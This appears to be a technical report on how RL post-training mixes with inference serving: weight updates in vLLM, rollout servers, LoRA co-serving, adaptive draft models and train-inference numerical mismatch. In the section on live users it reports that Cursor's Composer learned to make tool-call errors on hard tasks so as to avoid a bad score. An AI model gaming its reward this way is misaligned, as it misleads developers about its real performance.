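vLLM can also label each part of an answer with the version of the weights that wrote it. A request that one update interrupts gets two labels, for instance "7" for its first ten tokens and "8" for the rest. A trainer can use the labels to work out how stale each part is.

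At the end, the script starts a fresh copy of vLLM with the finished model, gives it each prompt and the beginning of the answer, and checks that it continues the answer as the updated server did. On NVIDIA GPUs, all thirteen continuations must match token for token. A server that passes this test behaves like one that had the new model from the start, so its later answers don't reveal that the model was updated.

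### Trainers that load vLLM

The process on the second GPU, which this script treats as the trainer, also loads vLLM code, to send the weights and to make its arithmetic reproducible. The process has a function for generating text, but the script never calls it. Hao and colleagues also import vLLM's code for sending weights in their general instructions for trainers, although a framework can use its own instead.

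A trainer that uses vLLM's code can therefore look like a server, even though all of the generation happens elsewhere. If the trainer computes gradients with FSDP, vLLM may again be its most recognisable library.

The "trainer" in the example doesn't train either, since it has no optimizer and never computes a gradient. The script's name refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the script actually replaces one finished model with another.

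A company might use the same interface to deploy a new version of its model without restarting its servers. Researchers also load new weights to test a model. The servers for INTELLECT-3 have a command that restores the original weights between experiments. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, sends weights to separate servers for evaluation. A weight update shows that a server's model has changed, but not that its answers are going to a trainer. Frequent updates for days would be better evidence of an RL run, but an inspector would need a record of the updates to notice them.

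### Rollout servers at full scale

The team behind Prime-RL, the RL framework of the company Prime Intellect, tested vLLM's new interface on GLM-5.1, a mixture-of-experts model. Sixteen machines, each with eight H200 GPUs, generated answers, and sixteen identical machines trained the model on a set of maths tasks. The rollout machines formed two groups of eight, each with four machines for prefill and four for decode. The rollout machines used an eight-bit version of the model, while the trainer used a sixteen-bit one.

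The run used 256 GPUs, half of which computed no gradients. Hao and colleagues report that it stayed stable for more than 100 steps and that the model's evaluation scores rose. The test shows that the interface works at this scale, but without a comparison run it doesn't show whether the interface is faster than the alternatives.

Moving the weights becomes a problem with the largest models. In a standard broadcast, every GPU on the rollout side receives the complete model, keeps its own part and discards the rest. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that sends each GPU only the part it needs.

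vLLM merges, transposes and slices the weights as it loads them, in different ways for different models, so it is hard to calculate in advance which numbers each GPU will keep. The new method has vLLM first load a dummy model, with the right dimensions but no data, and records every operation vLLM performs. During an update, the trainer repeats those operations on the real weights and sends only the results. On four machines, this and some further improvements cut the update time for a 235-billion-weight Qwen model from 64.72 seconds to 3.49. Transferring the roughly one trillion weights of Kimi K2 from 32 training machines to 16 rollout machines took 7.53 seconds.

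The new method also tolerates machine failures, whereas one failed machine can stop an entire broadcast. In a test with a 32-billion-weight model, the developers shut down a rollout engine at step 20 and again at step 40. Training continued with the remaining engines, and those that had been shut down rejoined at a later weight update. Rollout servers can therefore start and stop during a run, as ordinary servers do when demand changes, and their start and end times need not match the trainer's.

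Not every system uses vLLM's interface. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes a separate library that moves weights and coordinates the trainer and the servers without using the engines' own control commands. An inspector who looked only for calls to vLLM's update commands could miss a run that used it. The library can store incoming weights on the rollout side while the server keeps generating. The more usual method, according to *When Shards Fly* (2026), stops both the trainer and the servers until the slowest rollout engine has the complete new version.

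NVIDIA has added RL support to Dynamo, its system for distributing requests among many serving engines, though it still describes the support as experimental. In NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide*, the operator launches a vLLM worker with an RL option turned on. A control program then finds the worker's address, pauses the worker in keep mode, has it load a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from disk, and resumes it. The worker doesn't have to connect to the trainer, because it only reads a file.

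The RL option isn't a reliable sign of a rollout server, because Dynamo's main route for generating rollouts with SGLang doesn't need it. The control program's requests may be a better sign. Dynamo can return the numerical code of every token, the probability the model gave it and, with some engines, the experts that processed it. Trainers use this information, which people chatting with a model rarely want. But developers sometimes request token probabilities for other purposes, such as evaluation, so these requests don't prove that a job is training.

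### Rollouts from other companies and outside contributors

Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 using rollouts from servers run by another company, Fireworks AI. The starting model was Kimi K2.5, which also has about a trillion weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's trainer uploaded new weights to shared cloud storage after every step, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them. RL changes the weights only slightly at each step, so Cursor sent just the differences, which compressed to a few gigabytes, compared with about 2 TB for the complete model at two bytes per weight. The rollout clusters needed no direct connection to the training cluster, and transfers of a few gigabytes would be easy to overlook in a large data centre's traffic.

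Prime Intellect spread rollouts much more widely when it trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, in 2025. Outside contributors could join with their own machines, some of which had consumer-grade GPUs. These machines generated answers with vLLM, while a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted computed the gradients with FSDP. Generation and training ran as separate programs that exchanged only data and weights.

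In each round that Jaghouar and colleagues describe, the trainer sent 62 GB of new weights to relay servers and the contributors downloaded them, which took 14 minutes on average. Each machine chose its problems using a fixed formula so that nobody could pick only easy ones. It generated answers, ran any code they contained to test it, and uploaded the answers and scores as files. The trainer needed 4,096 answers for each round, sixteen for each of 256 problems.

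Prime Intellect could not assume that strangers had used the right model, so the contributors' software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results as it generated each answer. A trusted machine then ran a prefill over the finished text and compared the results with the fingerprint. A prefill is up to a hundred times faster than generating the text. Prime Intellect also checked for answers that a contributor had cut short or produced with a smaller model. Prime Intellect rejected files that failed, penalised the machines that sent them and removed those machines from the run.

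These contributors were training a model only in the wide sense. Their machines never computed a gradient, but they generated answers only for training and sent them only to the trainer. The contributors' machines did about four and a half times as much arithmetic as the trainer, so a count of training compute that uses the narrow sense would include less than a fifth of the total.

The contributors' software doesn't show whether a job is part of training or only inference. vLLM is a standard serving engine, and the fingerprints are a general method for checking inference, which a paying customer might also want. A cloud company that rented a GPU to one contributor would see a small serving job that regularly downloaded a large file and uploaded some smaller ones. Prime Intellect's ledger did list each project's category, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation or distributed reinforcement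 learning, but only because Prime Intellect had declared it.

For INTELLECT-3, a larger model with 106 billion weights, Prime Intellect used one central cluster instead. The RL stage ran on 60 machines with eight H200 GPUs each, 16 of them for training and 44 for generation, so almost three-quarters of the GPUs computed no gradients. Every rollout machine was an independent vLLM server with a standard web interface plus two extra commands, one to update the weights and one to restore the originals. The servers loaded new weights while they were generating answers, and the framework discarded any answer generated with more than eight versions of the weights. A step took about 25 minutes with these mid-answer updates and more than twice as long without them.

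Senghaas and colleagues also used the same servers for evaluation, mixing test questions in with the rollout requests to measure the model's progress during training. The trainer learned from the rollouts but not from the test answers, so only the rollouts count as training in the wide sense. A single server process can therefore do training and evaluation work at the same time, and no single label would describe it accurately.

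### Live users as a source of rollouts

Developers often try to make rollouts resemble real use. Poolside's rollouts for two coding models used the same tools, chat format and control software as its commercial product, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor goes further and trains on its customers' actual requests.

It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Users either accept a suggestion or ignore it, and their choices provide the scores. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a simplified example gives the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability that the user accepts is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is

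0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to make no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. The real scoring is more complicated but follows the same principle. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

The training method needs answers from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version to users and see how they reacted. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

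Cursor later applied a similar method to its coding agent, Composer, and described it in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that each cycle turns billions of tokens from user interactions into scores, updates all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison test with real users, code edits by the improved model were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the project, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

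The gains are small, but user traffic clearly shaped the model's behaviour, sometimes in ways that Cursor did not want. At first Cursor discarded cases in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make such errors on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the errors as failures.

The servers that answer Cursor's users are doing inference in the narrow sense, because the gradients are computed later. The wide sense is harder to apply than it was for INTELLECT-2, because each answer is both something a programmer asked for and uses, and something Cursor wants as training data. If any training purpose is enough, all the requests that feed the trainer count as training, which could be a very large share of the company's inference. If only the main purpose counts, probably none of them do. Another test is whether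 the answer would have been generated even if nobody trained on it. Most of Cursor's would have been, whereas the INTELLECT-2 contributors would have had no reason to generate theirs.

Inspecting the servers more closely might not help, because much of the evidence is outside them. Cursor's editor records what users do with the answers, and other systems turn those records into scores. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version, in which a slightly modified code editor plug-in reports whether the user pressed Tab within ten seconds. The engine that generated the suggestion doesn't need to load anything new for this. A company can also save its users' conversations and decide months later to train on them. In that case, nobody could have known when the server ran that its answers would become training data.

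## Fine-tuning inside serving engines

Cursor's servers supplied training data while they answered users, but the gradients were computed elsewhere. In co-serving, the GPUs that answer users fine-tune a model at the same time, sometimes within the same serving engine. This reverses the arrangement in RL post-training, where a serving engine runs inside a training job.

### Idle capacity on serving GPUs

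An operator needs enough GPUs for the busiest moments, so some capacity goes unused the rest of the time. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied the traffic of a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix. Over a representative twenty minutes, the average load was about 60 per cent of capacity, and the pattern was the same across six months of records.

*ConServe* (Qiao, Anzai and colleagues, 2024) found even more unused capacity. In its tests, an H100 running a Llama model with 8 billion weights could process about 5,000 tokens per second with acceptable delays, roughly the peak load in a sample of ChatGPT traffic from a university campus. At the average load of 2,000 tokens per second, over 70 per cent of the GPU's capacity was idle. Renting extra GPUs only for the peaks is difficult because the load can triple within a few seconds.

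Fine-tuning suits the idle capacity because nobody is waiting for each token. *LeMix* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most companies still do it on separate machines. *MuxTune* (Xue, Pan and colleagues) adds that providers who sell fine-tuning start a separate copy of the model for each task. If a company has few GPUs, setting some aside for fine-tuning leaves fewer to serve its users.

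### Why LoRA fits

Ordinary fine-tuning would be hard to combine with serving because it changes all the weights, including those used to answer users. LoRA keeps the main weights frozen, so training and serving can share one copy of them.

For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). The model then uses W + BA in place of W. The rank, r, is small. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many.

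The forward pass in LoRA fine-tuning is the same computation as prefill, because all the tokens in a training example, like those in a user's prompt, are available from the start. The only difference is that training has to keep the activations.

Serving engines already have a feature that lets a training example join a batch of users' requests. Companies often offer many fine-tuned versions of one model, each with its own adapter. A server with a single adapter can add BA to W in advance and run the result as an ordinary model. With several adapters this is impossible, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*, point out, since each one would need a different W. Multi-LoRA batching keeps the adapters separate. For an input x from a request that uses adapter i, the engine computes

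y = Wx + Bᵢ(Aᵢx).

The first term takes far more computation than the second, and it uses the same W for every request, so the engine can compute it for the whole batch at once. Special kernels then add the small second term, using each request's adapter. Both vLLM and SGLang support this. A training example can go through the engine as another request with another adapter, and the engine then needs only a backward pass and an optimizer step to train on it.

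### FlexLLM, LLMStation and DeltaServe

A co-serving system has to train without making users wait too long. Operators usually limit both the time until the first token of an answer and the time between later tokens. Three research systems fit training within these limits in different ways.

FlexLLM (Oliaro, Miao and colleagues, 2024) divides each training text into small groups of tokens. At each step, it first schedules the users' tokens and then adds training tokens. If there are c users' tokens, it adds the largest number of training tokens, s, for which the predicted time f(c, s) is within the limit.

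The backward pass is harder to divide, because each token's keys and values affect every later token. FlexLLM therefore starts at the end of the text and works backwards, adding up the gradients for the keys and values as it goes. It runs this work in a second GPU stream, a separate queue of operations, alongside users' requests. It also discards activations that would be used only to compute gradients for frozen weights. This and other measures reduce memory use by up to 80 per cent.

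Oliaro and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights on four A100 GPUs. At 20 requests per second, FlexLLM trained on 7,200 tokens per second, compared with 3,800 when three GPUs ran vLLM and one ran the fine-tuning package LlamaFactory. FlexLLM still trained at more than three-quarters of its speed under light traffic.

*Resource Multiplexing in Tuning and Serving Large Language Models* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMStation, which modifies Autograd, the part of PyTorch that computes gradients, so that training can pause and resume. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it can pause at each of the 32 layers. The paper reports 1.38 to 14.77 times the throughput of earlier systems. According to Chen and colleagues, LLMStation fits training into decode steps, when much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity is idle. But users are waiting for their next token during those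 steps, so each step leaves little time for training.

DeltaServe, which Chen and colleagues presented in July 2026, can add training to prefill as well as decode. It processes each training example whole to avoid the repeated reads in FlexLLM, where the GPU has to read the model's weights again for each small group of tokens. DeltaServe is an add-on for existing engines, not a separate engine.

| | FlexLLM | LLMStation | DeltaServe |
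|---|---|---|---|
| Training forward pass | A few tokens at a time, beside users' tokens | During decode steps | Whole examples, handled like prompts |
| Backward pass | In small pieces, in a second GPU stream | In a form that can pause at each layer | In a separate process that pauses for users' prompts |
| Serving engine | FlexFlow Serve | Modified vLLM | vLLM, SGLang or S-LoRA, with additions |

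### One training example in DeltaServe

With vLLM as the serving engine, a training example goes through these steps:

1. **Waiting.** DeltaServe converts the training texts into tokens and keeps them apart from the queue of users' requests.
2. **Admission.** When vLLM has chosen the users' requests for its next batch, DeltaServe works out how long the batch may take. In the tests on A100 GPUs, the limits were 400 milliseconds for the first token and 120 milliseconds between later ones. Suppose the oldest new request has already waited 150 milliseconds. It can wait another 250, but users in the middle of an answer need their next token within 120, so the batch has 120 milliseconds. DeltaServe adds training examples, shortest first, and stops when another would exceed this limit or fill the memory reserved for activations.
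3. **Shared forward pass.** vLLM runs the users' requests and the training examples as one batch. It handles each example as a prompt that needs no answer, with an adapter reserved for training. DeltaServe removes the example before vLLM generates a token for it.
4. **Saved activations.** Small pieces of added code, called hooks, copy the training tokens' activations into a buffer. To save memory, they copy only the input to each layer. For the Llama model in the tests, this takes 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 0.25 MB per token. The backward pass begins once there are 256 training tokens, which take up about 64 MB.
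5. **Backward pass.** A separate process reads the model and the saved activations directly from shared GPU memory. It recomputes the activations that the hooks did not save, calculates the loss and the gradients, and updates the adapter. DeltaServe admits no new examples until it finishes.
6. **Giving way to users.** The backward process checks a flag at every layer and pauses if a batch with a new prompt needs the GPU. It can continue during decode.

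Admission depends on predicting how long a batch will take. DeltaServe uses the formula

T ≈ α Σ(nᵢ + D)² + β(N + D) + γF + εK + c,

where nᵢ is the length of each prompt, N their total length, D the number of answers in progress, F the number of training tokens and K the size of the key-value cache. The terms cover, in order, attention, the other work in each layer, saving activations, reading the cache and a fixed overhead. DeltaServe estimates the coefficients by timing sample batches before the service opens, and adjusts them while it runs.

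It needs two sets of coefficients because adding training can slow down the whole batch. vLLM normally replays a recorded sequence of kernels, known as a CUDA graph, which avoids the delay of launching each kernel separately. The hooks cannot run inside a CUDA graph, so vLLM has to launch the kernels one by one whenever a batch includes training. This can make a small batch take nearly ten times as long.

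When there are no user requests, DeltaServe can run a forward pass with only training examples. If a request arrives, it abandons the pass at the next layer. In a test on one consumer GPU, this kept the average delay within 0.7 per cent of that of vLLM running without training. For the slowest 5 per cent of requests, delays rose by 8 per cent, compared with 27 per cent when DeltaServe had to finish the pass first.

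### How well DeltaServe works

Chen and colleagues compared three setups on four A100s, all using Llama 3-8B and a rank-16 adapter. DeltaServe and LLMStation each used all four GPUs for both inference and fine-tuning. The third setup split the GPUs, with vLLM on three and torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, on the fourth. DeltaServe stayed within the delay limits for every request.

| Traffic | DeltaServe's training speed (tokens per second) | Compared with LLMStation | Compared with the split setup | Requests within limits in LLMStation |
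|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, lighter bursts | 1,797 | 3.5 times | 77% more | 100% |
| Longer, heavier bursts | 1,233 | 2.6 times | 21% more | 83% |
| Nutanix recording | 1,418 | 2.9 times | 39% more | 85% |

Users can notice a difference even when answers stay within the limits. On the Nutanix recording, answers took 45 per cent longer on average with DeltaServe than with the split setup, because DeltaServe is designed to use the time that the limits allow. In the heavier bursts, answers took 20 per cent less time, because DeltaServe could reduce training and give users all four GPUs.

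An operator can also train more slowly to keep answers fast. On one consumer GPU, DeltaServe trained on 507 tokens per second when it used only the gaps between users' batches, and answers took 2 per cent longer than without training. Mixing training with users' requests in the same batches raised the training speed to 934 tokens per second but slowed answers more.

The developers made these comparisons themselves, with one fairly small model. But the design seems to work beyond vLLM, since Chen and colleagues also added it to SGLang and S-LoRA, a research engine, and met the delay limits with both.

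### What each process loads

DeltaServe's serving process loads vLLM and PyTorch, as an ordinary server does, along with about 4,000 lines of DeltaServe's own code. The backward process needs PyTorch to compute gradients and update the adapter, but it doesn't need a specialised training engine such as DeepSpeed or Megatron. It doesn't schedule requests or generate answers, so it might not load vLLM.

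A record for each process could therefore show one process that looks like a normal server and another that uses PyTorch on the same GPU, and an inspector might ask what the second process was doing. A record for the whole job would lose this hint of training, because it would merge the two processes' lists and vLLM already loads PyTorch. Apart from DeltaServe's own code, the merged list would match that of an ordinary vLLM server.

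FlexLLM runs fine-tuning and serving in one program, so separating the record by process would not distinguish them. *Loquetier* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes another research system that combines LoRA fine-tuning and serving in this way.

LLMStation's package names are even less informative. The installation instructions in its published code, llm-db's *llmstation*, require modified versions of PyTorch 2.4.0 and vLLM 0.6.3. They include torchtune only in a separate environment for the systems He and colleagues used for comparison. The change that makes training possible is inside PyTorch.

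### Draft models that learn during serving

A service can also train a small draft model while its main model stays fixed. Many operators use draft models to speed up generation through speculative decoding. The draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass and keeps those before the first rejection. A single pass can therefore produce several tokens with no loss of quality.

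If the main model accepts each proposed token with probability α, and the draft model proposes γ tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is approximately

(1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α).

When the draft model proposes four tokens at a time, raising the acceptance rate from 50 to 80 per cent increases the average output per pass of the main model from 1.9 tokens to 3.4. The speedup is smaller than this increase, because the draft model also takes time to run.

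Operators usually train the draft model in advance, and its proposals get worse when users start asking about different things or the operator updates the main model. *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2026) describes Aurora, a system from the cloud company Together AI and its research partners that keeps training the draft model while it is in use. An inference server runs both models in SGLang and sends the accepted and rejected tokens to a training server, which updates a copy of the draft model and periodically sends back the new weights. The inference server starts using them without interrupting the service.

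In a test of Aurora with MiniMax M2.1, a model with 229 billion weights, four H200 GPUs answered requests and a fifth trained the draft model. Training has its own GPU, so Aurora is not co-serving in the strict sense, but the service as a whole still includes training.

Wang and colleagues simulated user traffic with 40,000 prompts on subjects from mathematics to finance. They paired the main model, Qwen3-8B, with a draft model that started with random weights. With the subjects mixed together, the main model eventually accepted an average of 3.08 tokens per check, compared with 2.63 for a fixed draft model trained in advance. When the subjects came one after another, the new draft model reached 2.46 after about 10,000 requests, slightly below the fixed one's 2.57. Continuing to train a well-trained draft model made generation 1.25 times as fast as leaving it fixed.

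*Draft, Verify, and Improve* (2025) describes a version in which one part of the main model makes the proposals and the rest checks them, so there is no separate draft model. The system updates the drafting part using live traffic, which means it is training part of the same model that answers users.

Together AI says it uses this kind of training in production. Its *AdapTive-LeArning Speculator System (ATLAS)* (2025) introduced a service for customers with dedicated servers. The service combines a fixed draft model with a smaller one that learns from their traffic. Its successor, ATLAS-2, continuously updates the draft model and swaps new versions into live services, according to the company's *Key research and product announcements at the AI Native Conf* (2026). Together AI reports that this speeds up established models by a further factor of 1.2.

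Updating a draft model is training in the narrow sense that its weights change. But the main model keeps its weights and still checks every token, so the service becomes faster without becoming more capable. A rule that counted every weight update as training would cover these updates too.

Software evidence could also make training the draft model look like RL post-training of the main model. Wang and colleagues treat draft-model training as a form of RL, with accepted tokens as the reward, and base their design on AReaL, an asynchronous RL framework. An inspector would find a serving engine that sends data to a trainer and regularly receives new weights, much like the rollout servers in the previous section.

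Sometimes an RL run trains a draft model alongside the main model, so that the main model trains faster. Together AI used ATLAS to speed up the rollouts in an RL run with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Over 1,400 training steps, the draft model's acceptance rate rose from below 10 per cent to above 80 per cent, and total training time fell by more than 60 per cent.

### Limits of co-serving

Evidence of production use is much weaker for LoRA co-serving than for draft models. FlexLLM, LLMStation and DeltaServe are research systems, and the Nutanix results come from replayed traffic, not a live service.

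The method also depends on small adapters. In the FlexLLM tests, the adapters had 9.4 million to 25.2 million weights, about one-thousandth as many as the models, which had 8 billion to 32 billion. Training so few weights can be enough to adapt a model to a customer or a task. Pre-training has to change all of a model's weights, so it cannot use the same frozen copy that serves users.

Spare capacity also limits how much training a serving engine can do. On the Nutanix recording, DeltaServe trained at a rate of about 120 million tokens per day on four GPUs, which is plenty for many fine-tuning datasets. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 22 years. Large providers have far more GPUs (DeepSeek serves R1 on about 3,000, according to Qiao and colleagues), but their spare capacity still shrinks whenever traffic rises.

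Operators can also fill that capacity with more inference. OpenAI and Anthropic charge less when customers are willing to wait up to 24 hours for answers, and ConServe schedules this kind of work around urgent requests. Deferred inference needs no backward pass or training data, so for many operators it may be a simpler use of idle GPUs than fine-tuning.

Co-serving could eventually include RL. Oliaro and colleagues argue that FlexLLM would suit RL, which needs both inference and training, although their main tests used a fixed set of training texts. If an operator combined co-serving with RL, the same GPUs could answer users, generate rollouts and update an adapter within a single serving system.

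## Model code and kernels shared by trainer and serving engine

Most RL frameworks contain two versions of a model's code, one in the training engine and one in the serving engine. Both should compute the same probabilities from the same weights, but their results differ slightly. This training-inference mismatch can make an RL run collapse. Some developers now prevent the mismatch by building the trainer's forward pass from the serving engine's code, so a library made for serving can perform part of the training computation.

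### Why the probabilities differ

A GPU stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, show this with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. The next bfloat16 number after 2 is 2.015625. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 twice can therefore give two results:

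(2 + 0.0078125) + 0.0078125 = 2

2 + (0.0078125 + 0.0078125) = 2.015625

In the first line, 2.0078125 lies exactly halfway between two bfloat16 numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2. The second addition is rounded down in the same way, so both small numbers are lost. In the second line, the small numbers are added together first, and their sum, 0.015625, is just enough to reach the next bfloat16 number.

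Many of the numbers inside a language model are sums of thousands of products. To compute a sum faster, an engine may split it among the cores of one GPU or among several GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, gave Qwen3-8B the same maths problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs. The outputs differed each time, and accuracy varied by more than 4 per cent. In RL, the trainer and the serving engine usually run fastest with different layouts, as in the HybridFlow example, where training split the model into eight parts and generation split it into two.

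A serving engine doesn't always reproduce even its own results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that commercial models can answer the same question differently even when the software always picks the most probable token. One cause is continuous batching, which keeps changing the number of requests in a batch. Many kernels add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

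The engines can also round at different points. Serving engines often fuse several operations into one kernel, which can keep intermediate results at 32 bits. Separate kernels may round them to 16 bits between operations.

### How mismatch disrupts training

For a token that the serving engine has generated, let q be the probability that the serving engine gave it, and p the probability that the trainer computes from the same weights. Yu and colleagues define the mismatch ratio as

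k = p ÷ q.

If the trainer and serving engine agreed exactly, k would be 1 for every token. It is usually close to 1, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a few tokens whose two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. In one answer, the serving engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. Yu and colleagues note that the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert.

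GRPO and PPO limit each update with a narrow band for the ratio of a token's current probability to its recorded one, and mismatch can interfere with this limit. Before the first update the ratio should be 1, but it is k if the recorded probability comes from the serving engine. Some tokens can then fall outside the band before the weights have changed, and the trainer may learn nothing from them. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) traces failed training to this effect. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites a run by Fireworks AI in which the limit discarded about 45 per cent of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with bitwise consistent engines discarded no tokens and stayed stable.

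The trainer can instead recompute the old probabilities itself, so that the ratio does start at 1. But the serving engine still generates the answers from a slightly different probability distribution than the one the trainer is updating. Zhong, Ling and colleagues tried both methods on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. The training reward fell to about 0.4 with the serving engine's probabilities and almost to zero with the trainer's. It stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, a serving engine they built to match the trainer exactly.

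*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch in a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Among tokens of similar uncertainty, the mismatch typically changed a token's log-probability by 65 to 96 per cent as much as one optimizer step did. The trainer's measurements of how the model had changed therefore contained an error comparable in size to the change itself.

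These errors don't cancel out, because the serving engine more often picks tokens that it gives a higher probability than the trainer does. The logarithm of k is therefore slightly negative on average across a rollout's tokens, and these logarithms add up over an answer. If k were 0.999 for every token, the product over a 1,000-token answer would be about 0.37. In the run Zhu and colleagues studied, accuracy on a maths competition fell from 34.3 per cent to 2.2 per cent by step 300.

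### Correcting the update

One response is to accept the mismatch and correct for it statistically. In importance sampling, the trainer multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability for that token to the serving engine's. This gives less weight to tokens that the serving engine generates too often and more to those it generates too rarely.

The exact correction removes the bias in each token's contribution, given the text before it, but a few tokens can dominate the update. Suppose the serving engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.05. The serving engine will rarely pick this token, but when it does, the token's contribution is multiplied by fifty. For a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error with the exact correction that was more than twenty times the bound with no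 correction.

Truncated importance sampling limits the weight to a fixed maximum, C:

weight = min(k, C).

If C is 2, the token in the example counts twice instead of fifty times. The correction is no longer exact, but the updates are much less erratic.

A fixed maximum ratio is too lenient for tokens with a high probability. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.95, a ratio of 1.5 means that the serving engine gave it only 0.63, which is a serious disagreement. For an improbable token, the same ratio might reflect only ordinary rounding. Yu and colleagues therefore use the limit 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant and p is the token's probability, so the limit tightens as p rises. On each of three mixture-of-experts models, this limit gave the best average accuracy of the methods they compared.

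Marek and Ryabinin (2026) argue in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that the main danger is drift, a consistent bias that accumulates at every training step. Their method adds a term to the update to cancel the drift. It worked at least as well as importance sampling on models of 0.6 to 30 billion weights with reduced-precision rollouts.

Statistical correction also takes time. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, truncated importance sampling made each step 15 to 21 per cent longer, because the trainer needed an extra forward pass to compute p. During this pass, the training engine does inference in the narrow sense. The correction only delayed the collapse, by 20 steps. Combining several corrections from step 200 prevented it, but made each step 35 to 47 per cent longer. Zhong, Ling and colleagues had more success with a small model when they combined truncated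 importance sampling with a rule that discarded answers with too much total mismatch. Training then closely followed the run without mismatch.

### Using vLLM's forward pass in the trainer

The other response is to make the engines compute identical results. This builds on Thinking Machines Lab's earlier batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In matrix multiplication, one core computes each complete sum, instead of several cores splitting a long one. This can be slower for small batches, which may leave many cores idle.

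Batch invariance makes a serving engine consistent with itself, but the trainer must also do the same arithmetic as the engine. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers of vLLM and TorchTitan achieved this in November 2025. They checked every kernel call in the forward pass and replaced any that did not match. Where vLLM had fused several operations into one, TorchTitan imported vLLM's fused operation.

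The imported operations had no backward pass, because inference never needs one. Suppose a vLLM kernel multiplies an input X by the weights W to get Y = XW. For training, the software also has to work out how the loss depends on X and W. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, the two gradients are

gradient for W = XᵀG, and gradient for X = GWᵀ,

where ᵀ means that the rows and columns of a matrix change places. The developers wrote backward functions like this in ordinary PyTorch and attached them to vLLM's operations. The trainer could then use the serving engine's arithmetic in the forward pass and still compute gradients.

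In a small test, the developers trained Qwen3 1.7B on school maths problems on one machine, alternating between generation and training. The probabilities matched exactly, and over 100 steps the model learned faster and reached a higher reward than with mismatched kernels. But the run was 2.4 times slower. The trainer and vLLM still had separate copies of the model code, so a small change to either copy could bring the mismatch back.

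Zhang and colleagues at Google later used the same approach on TPUs, the company's AI chips. Their trainer runs the serving engine's prefill computation, which processes complete texts, as training does, and adds separate rules for the backward pass.

Trainers had already begun to load vLLM to send it new weights, but the TorchTitan work uses vLLM's code in the training computation itself. A record of the functions called would show vLLM's forward operations in a process that generates no text.

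### One model definition

In 2026 TorchTitan's developers replaced separate model code for the trainer and vLLM with a single model definition, the code that specifies the layers and how they connect. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* describes this system and reports that veRL, OpenRLHF and most other frameworks keep separate definitions.

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, analyses a model's code and produces faster kernels for it. Because the trainer and serving engine in TorchTitan share a model definition, the compiler processes the model once and both use the result.

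The developers tested this with Qwen3 0.6B on eight H100 GPUs. Ten training steps took 446 seconds without compilation and 70 seconds with all the improvements. Most of the gain came from standard techniques, such as compiling the code and processing more text at once, which had already cut the time to 120 seconds. Sharing the compiled code saved about 36 seconds of start-up time. That saving would hardly matter in a run that lasts for days, so the main benefit of a shared definition is that developers no longer have to keep two copies identical.

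### IsoExec's contract between the engines

Even with a shared model definition, the trainer and serving engine may use different kernels for the same operation or divide a sum differently among GPUs. IsoExec, which Jiang and the team behind the RL framework SkyRL released in August 2026, records these choices in an "execution contract". It uses Megatron for training and vLLM for serving.

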